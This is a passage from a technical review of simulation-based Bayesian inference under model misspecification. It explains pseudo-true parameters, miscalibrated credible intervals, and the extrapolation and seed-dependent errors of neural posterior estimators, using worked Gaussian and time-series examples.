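| Readings have variance 4 | p(θ) | No | 0.60 | No | No |
| 10% of readings are contaminated | p(θ) | No | 13.2 | No | No |
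| Readings have the wrong sign | p(θ) and p(x) | Yes | 199 | No | No |
| Only data sets with x̄ above 1 are kept | p(θ given x) | No | −0.889 | Yes, by x | Yes |

When the prior is wrong, weighting by p*(θ)/p(θ) gives the correct loss of −0.869, provided the support condition holds. More simulations make the weighted average more precise and give a network more training examples with large values of θ.

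When the simulator assumes the right prior but the wrong noise variance, the weights p*(θ)/p(θ) all equal 1 and change nothing. Weighting by p*(x̄)/p(x̄) does not help either. The network's loss on simulated pairs averages −0.889 at every value of x̄, so any weighting by x̄ gives −0.889 again, while the real loss is 0.60. The correct weights, p*(x | θ)/p(x | θ), require the real noise distribution, and their variance is infinite whenever the real noise variance is at least twice the assumed one. A scientist who knew the real distribution could much more easily correct the simulator and run it again.

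Contamination does more damage because it moves the sample mean. If θ is 0, the expected sample mean is 0.5, about five posterior standard deviations from the truth. The average loss is 13.2 nats, compared with 1.419 for a network that ignores the data and returns the prior. The median would move by only about 0.14, so a network given the median would be much less wrong. As in the previous row, more simulations from the assumed process only bring a network closer to the wrong posterior. The scientist could add interference to the simulator, with its rate as another parameter, but that would change the assumed process.

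The last two rows show that misspecification in the oldest sense, where no parameter reproduces the data, is neither necessary nor sufficient for the network to be wrong about θ. When the sign is wrong, some parameter reproduces the data, but the posteriors are badly wrong. When the detector selects by sample mean, no parameter reproduces the stored data, because every Gaussian in the model sometimes gives a mean below 1, but every posterior is still correct.

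### The case for calling misspecification a shift

*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* treats misspecification as a separate problem from covariate, prior and concept shift. It argues that those shifts can still arise after a network has been validated on real data, whereas a misspecified model does not capture the real process to begin with. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, instead describe misspecification as a case of *unsupervised domain adaptation*, the problem of carrying a model over from a labelled source to an unlabelled target. Simulated pairs are the source, and real data sets are the target. Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, also treat misspecification as a problem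 of transfer between domains.

Elsemüller and colleagues' view works well when the parameter is a quantity that someone could measure. One of the experiments that Wehenkel and colleagues introduced, and that Ruhlmann and colleagues reused, infers the position of a hatch in a small wind tunnel from 50 air-pressure readings. The experimenters set the hatch precisely, so each real recording has a true label. A joint distribution p*(θ, x) therefore exists, and so does the network's expected loss on it. The whole gap between simulation and reality is then a product of two ratios:

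p*(θ, x) / p(θ, x) = [ p*(θ) / p(θ) ] · [ p*(x | θ) / p(x | θ) ]

The first ratio differs from 1 if the prior is wrong, which is prior shift, and the second differs from 1 if the simulator is wrong, which is concept shift. These two shifts account for the whole gap, so no fourth category is needed.

The parameter can have a true value even in the open setting. Ruhlmann and colleagues write that no true parameter exists there, but their pendulum experiment is a counterexample. The simulator leaves out friction, so no choice of amplitude and frequency makes it reproduce the decaying swing of a real pendulum. The real pendulum still has an amplitude and a frequency, and an estimate of them can be right or wrong.

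Treating misspecification as domain adaptation also makes a known error bound relevant. Elsemüller and colleagues cite it for two-class classifiers, where the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a distance between the two input distributions, and λ, the same smallest combined error that limits learners allowed to refuse a test set. The bound does not cover posteriors directly, but if it did, λ would have to account for all the harm from the reversed sign, because the source error is as low as possible and the inputs have not changed. Domain adaptation reduces the first two terms and assumes that λ is small.

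Elsemüller and colleagues found that whether such methods help depends on the source of the mismatch, so knowing that the inputs have shifted is not enough to choose a remedy. They trained networks to recover images of handwritten digits from blurred versions, and adapted some of the networks to represent real and simulated images similarly. When the real images were more blurred than the simulated ones, the best adapted network had an error of 0.109, compared with 0.169 for the ordinary network. When the real digits came from a different collection, which amounts to a wrong prior, the ordinary network had an error of 0.252 and all the adapted ones had errors above 0.31.

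### The case for keeping them apart

A shift is a difference between two distributions, whereas misspecification in the oldest sense is a relation between one distribution and a family of distributions. The table has examples of each without the usual consequences of the other, so treating the two terms as synonyms would lose information. The practical advice also differs. Under a shift, an analyst may be able to reweight old labeled data, but data from a wrong simulator may not be a true record of any population.

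A stronger objection is that some parameters exist only inside the model. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* includes an experiment with the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain how quickly people choose between two options. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence at an average rate called the drift, and responds when the total reaches a threshold. Nobody can measure the drift directly, and if people actually decide in some other way, there may be no true drift to compare with the network's estimate.

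The real distribution of response times, p*(x), still exists in that case, but p*(θ) and p*(x | θ) do not. Both ratios in the product are therefore undefined, as is the expected loss on real data. One advantage of defining misspecification by the prior predictive distribution is that the definition requires no true parameter. The drawback is that even when the gap between p(x) and p*(x) is small, the parameters may not mean what the scientist takes them to mean.

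Black-hole masses have true values, so a loss on real data exists and the language of concept shift applies, but nobody can collect the labels needed to estimate that loss. Elsemüller and colleagues note that this is the typical situation in simulation-based inference. The impossibility result for unlabeled data then applies, so an analyst must add an assumption about how the simulator is wrong. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* explicitly assumes that the parameters are physically meaningful and that whatever the simulator leaves out corrupts the data without changing that meaning. It also warns that domain adaptation without this assumption can change what θ refers to while improving the fit to the data.

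The two views can therefore both be right, for different parameters. For a hatch position or a mass, misspecification is a shift in the joint distribution, and anyone who could obtain labeled real cases could use them to measure the resulting error. For a drift in a wrong model of decisions, no labeled real cases could exist. A psychologist could still test how well the fitted model predicts a person's next responses, because those are observable.

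## What inference returns when the assumed model is wrong

If a psychologist fits the drift-diffusion model to people who decide in some other way, the fit will still produce a posterior for the drift, and with enough responses that posterior will be narrow. The network may add errors of its own on unfamiliar data, but the problem would remain even if the network returned the assumed model's exact posterior for every data set.

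### The value a wrong model settles on

Let p*(x) be the real distribution of a single reading, and let x₁, …, xₙ be independent draws from it. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior odds between any two parameter values:

p(θ₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) / p(θ₂ | x₁, …, xₙ) = [ p(θ₁) / p(θ₂) ] · exp( Σ log [ p(xᵢ | θ₁) / p(xᵢ | θ₂) ] )

The sum has n terms, so in a large sample it is roughly n times the average of one term under p*. Adding and subtracting log p*(x) turns that average into a difference between two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

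E[ log p(x | θ₁) − log p(x | θ₂) ] = KL( p*(x) ‖ p(x | θ₂) ) − KL( p*(x) ‖ p(x | θ₁) ), where x is a draw from p*(x)

If θ₁ has the smaller divergence, the odds in its favor grow exponentially with n, while the prior contributes only a fixed factor. The posterior therefore gathers around the value with the smallest divergence, which is the pseudo-true parameter:

θ* = the θ that minimizes KL( p*(x) ‖ p(x | θ) )

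When the model is right, the smallest divergence is zero and θ* is the true parameter. A wrong model makes the smallest divergence positive, but the posterior odds depend only on differences between divergences, so the posterior does not show how badly θ* fits.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the real readings follow N(μ, 9) while the model assumes N(θ, 1). The divergence is then (θ − μ)²/2 + 2.90 nats per reading, so θ* = μ. No θ can remove the 2.90 nats, which add up to 290 nats over 100 readings, but they are the same for every θ and so cancel from the odds between values of θ. After 100 readings, a value of θ that lies 0.5 from the sample mean has a log likelihood 12.5 nats below the peak, a factor of about 270,000 in likelihood. This gap would be the same if the real variance were 1.

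Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior of a wrong model becomes confined to a set of one or more parameter values. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) describes this set as the values that minimize the expected negative log-likelihood or, equivalently, the divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters.

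When several parameter values tie for the best fit, the posterior may never settle, as Berk also showed with an example. In a simple case, the model allows only θ = −1 and θ = 1, with noise of variance 1, but the real readings follow N(0, 1). The two values fit equally badly, and the log odds between them equal twice the sum of the readings, which is a random walk. If the prior odds are even, then after 100 readings the posterior favors one of the values, determined by chance alone, by more than 1,000 to 1 about 73 percent of the time.

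### Why the intervals lose their coverage

A wrong model may have no true parameter for an interval to contain, so statisticians often ask how often the interval contains θ* instead. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) calls a 95 percent credible set well calibrated if, in large samples from the real process, it contains θ* with 95 percent probability.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that credible sets from a wrong model generally fail this test. For a single parameter, their result compares two variances. In a large sample, the posterior is approximately Gaussian, with its center at the maximum-likelihood estimate and a variance of

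1 / (nV)

where V is the curvature of the divergence at θ*. The estimate itself varies from one real data set to the next, with a variance of

S / (nV²)

where S is the variance, over real readings, of the slope of log p(x | θ) at θ*. If the model is right, S equals V and the two variances agree, which is why credible intervals usually have the right coverage in large samples. If the model is wrong, S and V can differ by any factor. The posterior still narrows at the usual rate, around the right center for θ*, but its width no longer matches its error.

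Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a Gaussian model that assumes a variance of 1. The slope of log p(x | θ) with respect to θ is x − θ, so S equals the real noise variance, while V is 1 regardless of that variance.

Suppose the real noise has a standard deviation of 3. The posterior from 100 readings still has a standard deviation of 0.0995. The sample mean, however, now has a standard deviation of 3/√100 = 0.3 around the true parameter. The 95 percent interval reaches only 1.96 × 0.0995 = 0.195 to either side of its center, about two-thirds of a standard deviation of the actual error. Ignoring the slight pull of the prior, its coverage is

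2Φ(1.96/3) − 1 ≈ 0.49

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The interval misses the truth about half the time.

| Real noise standard deviation | Posterior standard deviation | Typical error of the posterior mean | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 49% |
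| 10 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 16% |

As the table suggests, coverage approaches 0 when the real noise is much larger than assumed and 1 when it is much smaller. (Kleijn and van der Vaart's text lists these two cases in the wrong order.) Collecting more data does not correct the coverage. With 10,000 readings and a noise standard deviation of 3, the posterior standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the typical error to 0.03, so coverage stays at 49 percent.

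The network's real inputs look much like its training inputs. Across data sets, the sample mean follows N(0, 1.09) in reality and N(0, 1.01) in the simulations, so values beyond ±1.97 make up about 6 percent of the real sample means and 5 percent of the simulated ones. A network that reads only the mean therefore had plenty of training data in the range where it is used, and it outputs the exact posterior of the assumed model. Giving the network all 100 readings would not change that posterior, although a test of their spread could detect the wrong variance.

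The network's validation loss is still −0.889 nats, but its expected loss on real data is about 3.07, compared with 1.419 for returning the prior. The exact posterior does worse than the prior, even though its mean is typically within about 0.3 of the truth, because the logarithmic loss heavily penalizes its false confidence.

A scientist with the individual readings can correct the interval's width. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, note that economists widely use a "sandwich" formula for standard errors, which White discussed in 1982. It estimates both S and V from the real data. Here it replaces the standard error of 0.1 with the sample standard deviation divided by √100, or about 0.3, which restores coverage to roughly 95 percent. The correction does not move the center of the interval, so it helps only if the scientist wants to know θ*.

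The standard posterior narrows because it evaluates parameter values one at a time. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a *predictively oriented* posterior. Both are distributions Q over parameters that balance fit to the data against distance from the prior. The standard posterior measures fit by averaging log p(x | θ) over Q, whereas the predictively oriented one averages p(x | θ) over Q and then takes the logarithm. The predictively oriented posterior can therefore stay spread out when a mixture of parameter values fits the data better than any single value.

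If the model assumes readings come from N(θ, 1) but they actually come from N(μ, 9), averaging the model over θ drawn from N(μ, 8) reproduces their distribution exactly. In a large sample, the predictively oriented posterior would therefore keep a standard deviation of about 2.8, while the standard posterior would shrink to a point. The wider posterior would predict new readings well, but it would be far too vague as an estimate of the mean μ, which 10,000 readings determine to within about 0.03.

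### A moving-average model of a volatile series

In the Gaussian example the pseudo-true parameter is the true one. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* works through a case where the assumed and real processes have almost nothing in common, adapted from *Robust Approximate Bayesian Inference with Synthetic Likelihood* (2019). The scientist assumes a *moving-average* process, in which each value in a series is a new random shock plus a multiple of the previous one:

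yₜ = wₜ + θ wₜ₋₁, where each wₜ is an independent draw from N(0, 1)

A positive θ makes neighboring values tend to move together, and a negative θ makes them tend to alternate. The prior for θ is uniform from −1 to 1.

The real series comes from a *stochastic volatility* process, of a kind that resembles financial returns. Calm and turbulent periods alternate, but neighboring values are uncorrelated:

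yₜ = exp(zₜ/2) uₜ, with zₜ = −0.76 + 0.90 zₜ₋₁ + 0.36 vₜ

Here uₜ and vₜ are independent draws from N(0, 1), and zₜ controls the volatility.

The scientist observes 100 values and reduces them to two summaries, the average of yₜ² and the average of yₜyₜ₋₁. Under the assumed process, their expected values are 1 + θ² and θ. Under the real process, zₜ has a long-run mean of −0.76/0.10 = −7.6 and a variance of 0.36²/0.19 ≈ 0.68, so the average of yₜ² approaches exp(−7.6 + 0.34) ≈ 0.0007. The average of yₜyₜ₋₁ approaches 0. No θ can match both averages, because 1 + θ² is never below 1.

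The Euclidean distance between the expected summaries is 1.00 at θ = 0 and rises to 2.24 at θ = ±1, so the pseudo-true value under this distance is 0. That value is also sensible, since it correctly describes neighboring values as uncorrelated.

Kelly and colleagues applied approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), neural posterior estimation and two other methods to this problem. One, *Bayesian synthetic likelihood*, treats the summaries as Gaussian, with a mean and covariance estimated from simulations at each θ. The other, *neural likelihood estimation*, trains a network to estimate the distribution of the summaries for each θ and then applies Bayes' theorem.

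| Method | Posterior for θ |
|---|---|
| Approximate Bayesian computation | Concentrates around 0 as the tolerance shrinks |
| Bayesian synthetic likelihood | Has several peaks and concentrates away from 0 |
| Neural posterior estimation | Performs well, with 0 as the target |
| Neural likelihood estimation | Concentrates at the boundary of the allowed range |

The original study had already found that synthetic likelihood failed across 50 simulated data sets, producing a posterior with two separate peaks and little probability near 0. A scientist who trusted that posterior would conclude that the series has strong autocorrelation, when it has none.

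### Why the answer depends on the distance

ABC, as applied here, measures the mismatch in absolute terms, whereas synthetic likelihood measures it relative to how much the summaries vary in simulations. At θ = 0, the simulated variance averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the observed variance of 0.0007 is about 7 standard deviations too low. At θ = 1, the simulated variance averages 2, which is farther from the data, but its standard deviation is 0.35, so the observed value is less than 6 standard deviations away. Across both summaries, allowing for their correlation, the squared relative distance is 49.9 at θ = 0 and 39.7 at θ = ±1. The synthetic likelihood also includes a normalizing factor that favors θ = 0, but the likelihood is still about 50 times higher at θ = ±1.

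In *Synthetic likelihood in misspecified models*, Frazier, Nott and Drovandi (2021) ruled out simulation noise as the cause by using exact formulas for the mean and covariance of the summaries. They varied the real variance and kept the autocorrelation at zero. With a variance of 0.75 or 0.99, close to what the model allows, the posterior had a single peak near 0. At 0.50 the peak was flat. At 0.25 and 0.10 it split into two in large samples, and at 0.01 the probability moved to the boundary. Raising the likelihood to a power below 1, a common remedy for overconfidence, did not help because it widens the peaks without moving them.

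The exact posterior of the assumed model differs from the ABC and synthetic-likelihood results. The real values are tiny compared with the assumed shocks, so their likelihood is close to that of a series of zeros, which is proportional to √(1 − θ²) except very near ±1. Given either the full series or the two summaries, the exact posterior has one broad peak at 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also smallest at 0, but the minimum is so shallow that the series would need more than 100,000 values to bring the posterior standard deviation down to 0.1.

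The two peaks of the synthetic likelihood come from using a Gaussian approximation far out in its tail, where it is poor. Both neural methods aim at the exact posterior, so their disagreement comes from the networks' errors on summaries unlike their training data. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) describes these errors as worsening the general loss of coverage. Kelly and colleagues explain that neural likelihood estimation behaves like synthetic likelihood here because the simulated summaries are nearly Gaussian, but they consider the behavior of either network hard to predict.

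Even without such errors, different distances can give different pseudo-true values. For the contaminated readings, minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives their mean, which the interference shifts much more than their median. The divergence gives outliers more influence because it heavily penalizes a model that assigns low probability to values that occur.

Small changes to an algorithm can have the same effect. Frazier and colleagues applied two versions of ABC to 100 Gaussian readings with a true mean of 1, using the sample mean and variance as summaries. The simulator assumed a variance of 1, while the real variance ranged from 0.5 to 5. The basic version's estimate drifted from 1 only gradually as the mismatch grew. The other version, a popular refinement that adjusts the accepted parameters by linear regression, became unstable even under mild misspecification. Frazier and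 colleagues proved that the two versions can concentrate on completely different parameter values, although they agree when the model is right.

### When a pseudo-true answer is useful

*Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes the value that minimizes the divergence as a "wrong-yet-interpretable estimate". Kelly and colleagues also cite the statistician David Freedman's harsher view that inference under such a complete mismatch may be meaningless except as descriptive statistics. Which description fits depends on the scientist's question.

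In the Gaussian example, θ* is the mean of the real readings whatever the shape or size of the noise, provided the mean exists. A scientist who wants the mean can use θ*, with a corrected width. In the moving-average example, θ = 0 is a good answer to whether neighboring values are correlated, but the fitted model is a very poor basis for assessing financial risk because its standard deviation is 1, while that of the real series is about 0.027.

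A pseudo-true value can also have a clear meaning other than the intended one. Andrews and colleagues discuss models that estimate the effect of a treatment from random differences in who is encouraged to take it. Suppose a lottery offers places on a training course. Half the applicants would attend if offered a place and would earn $2,000 more as a result. The other half would not attend even if offered a place, but would earn $6,000 more if they did. A model that assumes the same effect for everyone returns $2,000, the average for those who respond to the offer, while the average for all applicants is $4,000. The lower figure is useful for deciding whether to offer more places, but not for deciding whether to make the course compulsory. With a single lottery, the model fits the data perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal that the effects differ. The simulator with a constant offset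 is a worse case, because its pseudo-true value has no useful meaning.

Andrews and colleagues examined when a Bayesian could justify expecting the best-fitting value to be near the truth even though the model visibly fails to fit. Suppose a model assumes that two instruments both measure θ without bias, but after unlimited readings one averages 4 and the other 6. Least squares gives a pseudo-true value of 5, or 4.5 if the first instrument gets three times the weight. The unlimited readings eliminate sampling error, but θ could still be 4, 6 or, if both instruments are biased, any other value. Choosing 5 amounts to assuming that the biases are as small as the data allow.

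Andrews and colleagues found that the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value if the scientist was almost certain beforehand that any biases were negligible and gave large ones extremely low probability. This justification fails if the scientist also gives even a little weight to a prior that allows substantial biases. The disagreement between the instruments is nearly impossible under the first prior, so the posterior weight shifts almost entirely to the second, under which θ remains uncertain.

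With a limit on the biases, a worse disagreement between the instruments oddly gives a narrower range for θ. If the squares of the biases may add up to at most 4, θ must lie within 1 of the midpoint. If the instruments had instead averaged 3.8 and 6.2, θ would have to lie within 0.75 of it.

Andrews and colleagues propose intervals that widen with the disagreement and need no such limit. They assume that, before seeing the data, the scientist considers biases of a given overall size equally likely in every direction. For the instruments that average 4 and 6, their 95 percent interval runs from about −7.7 to 17.7, because a single disagreement provides very little information about the size of the biases. With the same unlimited readings and equal weights, the assumed model's posterior is a single point at 5.

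## What a trained network returns on inputs unlike its simulations

A wrong model would give overconfident posteriors even if the network computed them perfectly. A trained network only approximates the exact posterior, and the approximation can be very poor on data unlike its simulations. The *extrapolation error* is the difference between the network's output and the assumed model's exact posterior on such data.

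*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), an older family of methods that draw samples from a posterior by evaluating the likelihood many times. Once an MCMC sampler has converged, its samples come from the assumed model's posterior, however badly that model fits the data. A network's output can differ from that posterior, and may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

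If the parameters have true values, the two errors add up in the network's expected loss on real data:

E[ −log q(θ | x) ] = E[ −log p(θ | x) ] + E[ log( p(θ | x) / q(θ | x) ) ], where (θ, x) is a draw from p*(θ, x)

The first term on the right is the loss of the exact posterior, and the second is the network's contribution. On simulated data, that contribution is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. On real data, it can have either sign because θ no longer follows p(θ | x). In the Gaussian example with a real noise standard deviation of 3, the exact posterior has a loss of about 3.07 nats. A network that mistakenly returned a posterior three times as wide would have a loss of 0.21 nats. But training does not favor mistakes that help on real data over mistakes that harm, because the training loss includes no real data.

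### One map for every data set

Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, trace extrapolation error in neural posterior estimation to the network learning a single map from all possible summaries to posteriors. The network is trained on simulations from the whole prior predictive distribution and then evaluated at the observed summaries, whereas approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) uses only the simulations close to those summaries. If the observed summaries lie far in the tail of the simulations, almost all the training examples are unlike them. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* calls the difference between the average loss and the accuracy at the observed data the *amortization gap*.

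In the Gaussian example, suppose the network receives the sample variance s² as well as the sample mean x̄. In the simulator, s² is independent of x̄ and has the same distribution at every θ, so the exact posterior ignores it. The network must learn this from simulations in which s² lies between 0.74 and 1.30 about 95 percent of the time. Suppose it learns a rule that is almost right:

posterior mean = 0.990 x̄ + 0.05 (s² − 1)

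The extra term raises the validation loss by about 0.0025 nats, which is too little to notice with 10,000 validation pairs. It lowers the coverage of 95 percent intervals by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But if the real readings have a standard deviation of 3, s² is about 9, and the extra term moves the posterior by 0.4, or about four posterior standard deviations. Real networks are not linear, so their errors may be less regular than this one.

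A network that received only x̄ could not make this mistake. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* found a similar pattern when estimating the two means of a two-dimensional Gaussian. As the noise in the data moved away from the assumed noise, the posterior means from a network with two learned summaries, the minimum for this task, stayed fairly close to the exact ones, while a network with four made larger errors. However, the two summaries gave no sign that the noise differed from what the model assumed.

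### Why the accuracy guarantees need compatibility

Frazier and colleagues prove that neural posterior estimation can match the large-sample accuracy of the exact posterior, but their proof requires compatible summaries. As before, let b* be the expected summary of the real data, and let q_N be the network after training on N simulations. Their central assumption is that the network's error at b* vanishes as N grows:

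E[ KL( p(θ | b*) ‖ q_N(θ | b*) ) ] ≤ γ_N², where γ_N → 0

Under this assumption and some regularity conditions, the network's posterior concentrates on parameters whose expected summaries match b*. It does so at the usual rate if N grows fast enough with the number of observations. If the exact posterior also becomes Gaussian with the correct width, so does the network's.

Training reduces the divergence only where the simulator produces summaries. Compatibility ensures that the simulator produces some summaries near b*. The simulator must match the expected summary at some θ, and at every θ near that value it must be reasonably likely to produce the summaries that real data usually have. Otherwise, Frazier and colleagues see "no hope" that the central assumption will hold.

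An incompatible b* may only be extremely improbable under the simulator, although they describe it as a value the simulator cannot produce. In the Gaussian example, the probability that a simulated data set has a sample variance of 4 or more is below 1 in 10³⁶. Unlimited simulations would eventually include such data sets, but no computer could run enough simulations to make one likely.

A simulator can be wrong and still compatible, for example when the real variance is 4, larger than the simulator assumes, but the network receives only the sample mean. The guarantee about the posterior's width then does not apply, because even the exact posterior is too narrow.

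Frazier and colleagues tested the importance of compatibility on a moving-average model with two parameters:

yₜ = wₜ + θ₁ wₜ₋₁ + θ₂ wₜ₋₂, where each wₜ is an independent draw from N(0, 1)

The summaries were the variance of the series and its first two autocovariances. The expected variance is 1 + θ₁² + θ₂², so it is never below 1. They set the observed variance first to 0.99, just below this minimum, and then to 0.01. In both cases they measured the divergence between the exact posterior and the network's for four sizes of training set. Adding simulations reduced the divergence when the variance was 0.99 but did not make the network more accurate when it was 0.01.

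### Different networks with the same validation loss

The network with the extra term 0.05(s² − 1) has the same expected validation loss as one with −0.05(s² − 1). At s² = 9, their posteriors are centered 0.8 apart, and their 95 percent intervals do not overlap. An analyst may get either network depending on the random seed, a number that sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

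D'Amour, Heller and colleagues brought wide attention to this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many predictors with about the same held-out performance. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on many more images. They tested both sets on the standard ImageNet validation images and on strongly corrupted versions of them. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

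| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

All the copies lost accuracy on the corrupted images, but some lost much more than others. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of accuracy across copies was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on standard ones. Choosing the copy with the best accuracy on standard images would not have helped much, because accuracy on standard images had little correlation with accuracy on corrupted ones.

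Later work shows that seeds matter less on familiar data than such figures suggest. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that the spread on a finite test set overstates how much the networks' true error rates differ. For standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the true rates have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 percentage points. However, there were genuine differences between training runs on test data from a shifted distribution.

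Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found an even larger contrast in speech recognition. They fine-tuned one model with six seeds on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on other audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, where the version that did best on audiobooks did worst. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes variation between seeds in the uncertainty of model comparisons, which raises the evidence needed to call one model better than another.

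Underspecification can occur even when the assumed model is exactly right. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with an infectious period of 10 days gives the same early growth as a rate of 1.2 per day with a period of 1 day. But at the peak, about 30 percent of the population is infectious in the first case and about 1.5 percent in the second.

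A correct posterior over β and D would be wide enough to include both cases. A network's posterior does not widen to reflect ambiguity in the network's weights, because it describes uncertainty about parameters such as β and D and takes the weights as given. D'Amour et al. and Ginjala et al. found the differences between networks using labeled data from the new source, which are rarely available in simulation-based inference.

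### Comparing networks with the exact posterior

Researchers can measure extrapolation error directly only on a problem with a computable likelihood, such as the drift-diffusion model of decisions. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* used a version with five parameters: a drift and a decision threshold for each of two experimental conditions, and the part of the response time not spent on the decision. For each data set, the paper compared 4,000 draws from a trained network with 4,000 from Stan, a widely used MCMC program.

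The comparison used 100 simulated data sets without contamination and 100 with each of three kinds of contamination. In the contaminated sets, 10 percent of the reaction times came from fast guesses, from very slow responses like those of a person whose mind has wandered, or from both. The table shows the distance between the two sets of draws, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

| Reaction times | Median distance between network and Stan | 95% interval |
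|---|---:|---:|
| Clean | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.56 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 | 1.44 to 3.40 |
| 10% slow responses | 0.55 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 10% fast and slow | 1.90 | 0.83 to 3.18 |

The network and Stan agreed closely on clean data and disagreed strongly when the data contained fast guesses. Both used the same data and the same wrong model, so the increase in the distance between their results measures the network's extrapolation error. Slow responses alone had a smaller effect, and its interval overlaps the one for clean data.

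These distances do not show whether the network or Stan was closer to the true drift. In the drift-diffusion model, no response can be faster than the non-decision time, which is the time taken by everything other than the decision. A single very fast guess therefore restricts the exact posterior to very short non-decision times. A network whose estimate did not shorten in response might have been closer to the true non-decision time, though only by luck.

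In *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) tested neural posterior estimation, neural likelihood estimation and *neural ratio estimation*. The last trains a classifier to distinguish matching pairs of parameters and data from mismatched ones, and the classifier's output can replace the likelihood in Bayes' theorem.

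Cannon and colleagues began with a Gaussian problem much like the one above, using the mean and standard deviation of 100 readings as summaries. On clean data, all three methods came close to the exact posterior. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the readings made all three badly wrong, and the posteriors from posterior estimation and likelihood estimation did not overlap. Networks retrained with other seeds always lost a similar amount of accuracy, but the error of any one network was unpredictable, so a fixed correction could not remove it.

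In their main experiments, Cannon and colleagues measured coverage in a way that isolates extrapolation error. For each distorted data set, they drew parameters from the assumed model's exact posterior and counted how many fell inside the network's region. By this measure, a network that returns the exact posterior has 95 percent coverage for its 95 percent regions, whatever process produced the data. Ordinary coverage is based on the true parameter, so it also reflects the errors of a wrong model.

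They applied the measure to 50 data sets per task, each in a clean version and at four increasing levels of distortion, with ABC as a baseline.

| Task | Distortion | Neural methods | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a Gaussian | Extra noise in every reading | Less conservative and more variable as distortion grew; ratio estimation did best at high levels | Conservative at every level |
| Stochastic volatility | A burst of high volatility | Much worse as distortion grew | Not conservative |
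| Benchmark with five parameters | Added noise | More overconfident and more variable as distortion grew | Slightly overconfident at the highest level only |

No method was reliable on all three tasks. ABC did well on two of them, and it avoids a network's extrapolation error because it uses the simulations nearest to the data. But it only approximates the exact posterior and usually needs many more simulations.

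### More simulations, larger networks and ensembles

With compatible summaries, adding simulations can bring a network close to the exact posterior. Frazier and colleagues show this with a model of particles that weaken steel. With 1,000 observations and 1,000 simulations, the network's 80 percent intervals were too wide and contained the true particle rate in 97 percent of runs. That share fell to 84 percent with about 32,000 simulations and to 80 percent with a million.

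The number of simulations needed grows with the number of parameters and summaries. For five parameters, ten summaries, 1,000 observations and a fairly smooth posterior, one theoretical estimate is about 178,000 simulations, ignoring a logarithmic factor and unknown constants. Most applications use a few thousand.

When the observed summaries are incompatible with the model, adding simulations widens the range of the training data very slowly. In the Gaussian example, the largest sample variance among a million simulations is typically about 1.8, and among 100 million it is about 2.0. If the observed variance is 9, the network must extrapolate far beyond its training data in both cases.

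More varied data may help more than more data of the same kind. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their training data from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech, the seed's effect on accuracy differences between demographic groups grew by 37 percent. Adding harder recordings, for a total of 960 hours, reduced the effect on most measures but did not remove it. In simulation-based inference, adding a new kind of data means changing the simulator or the prior.

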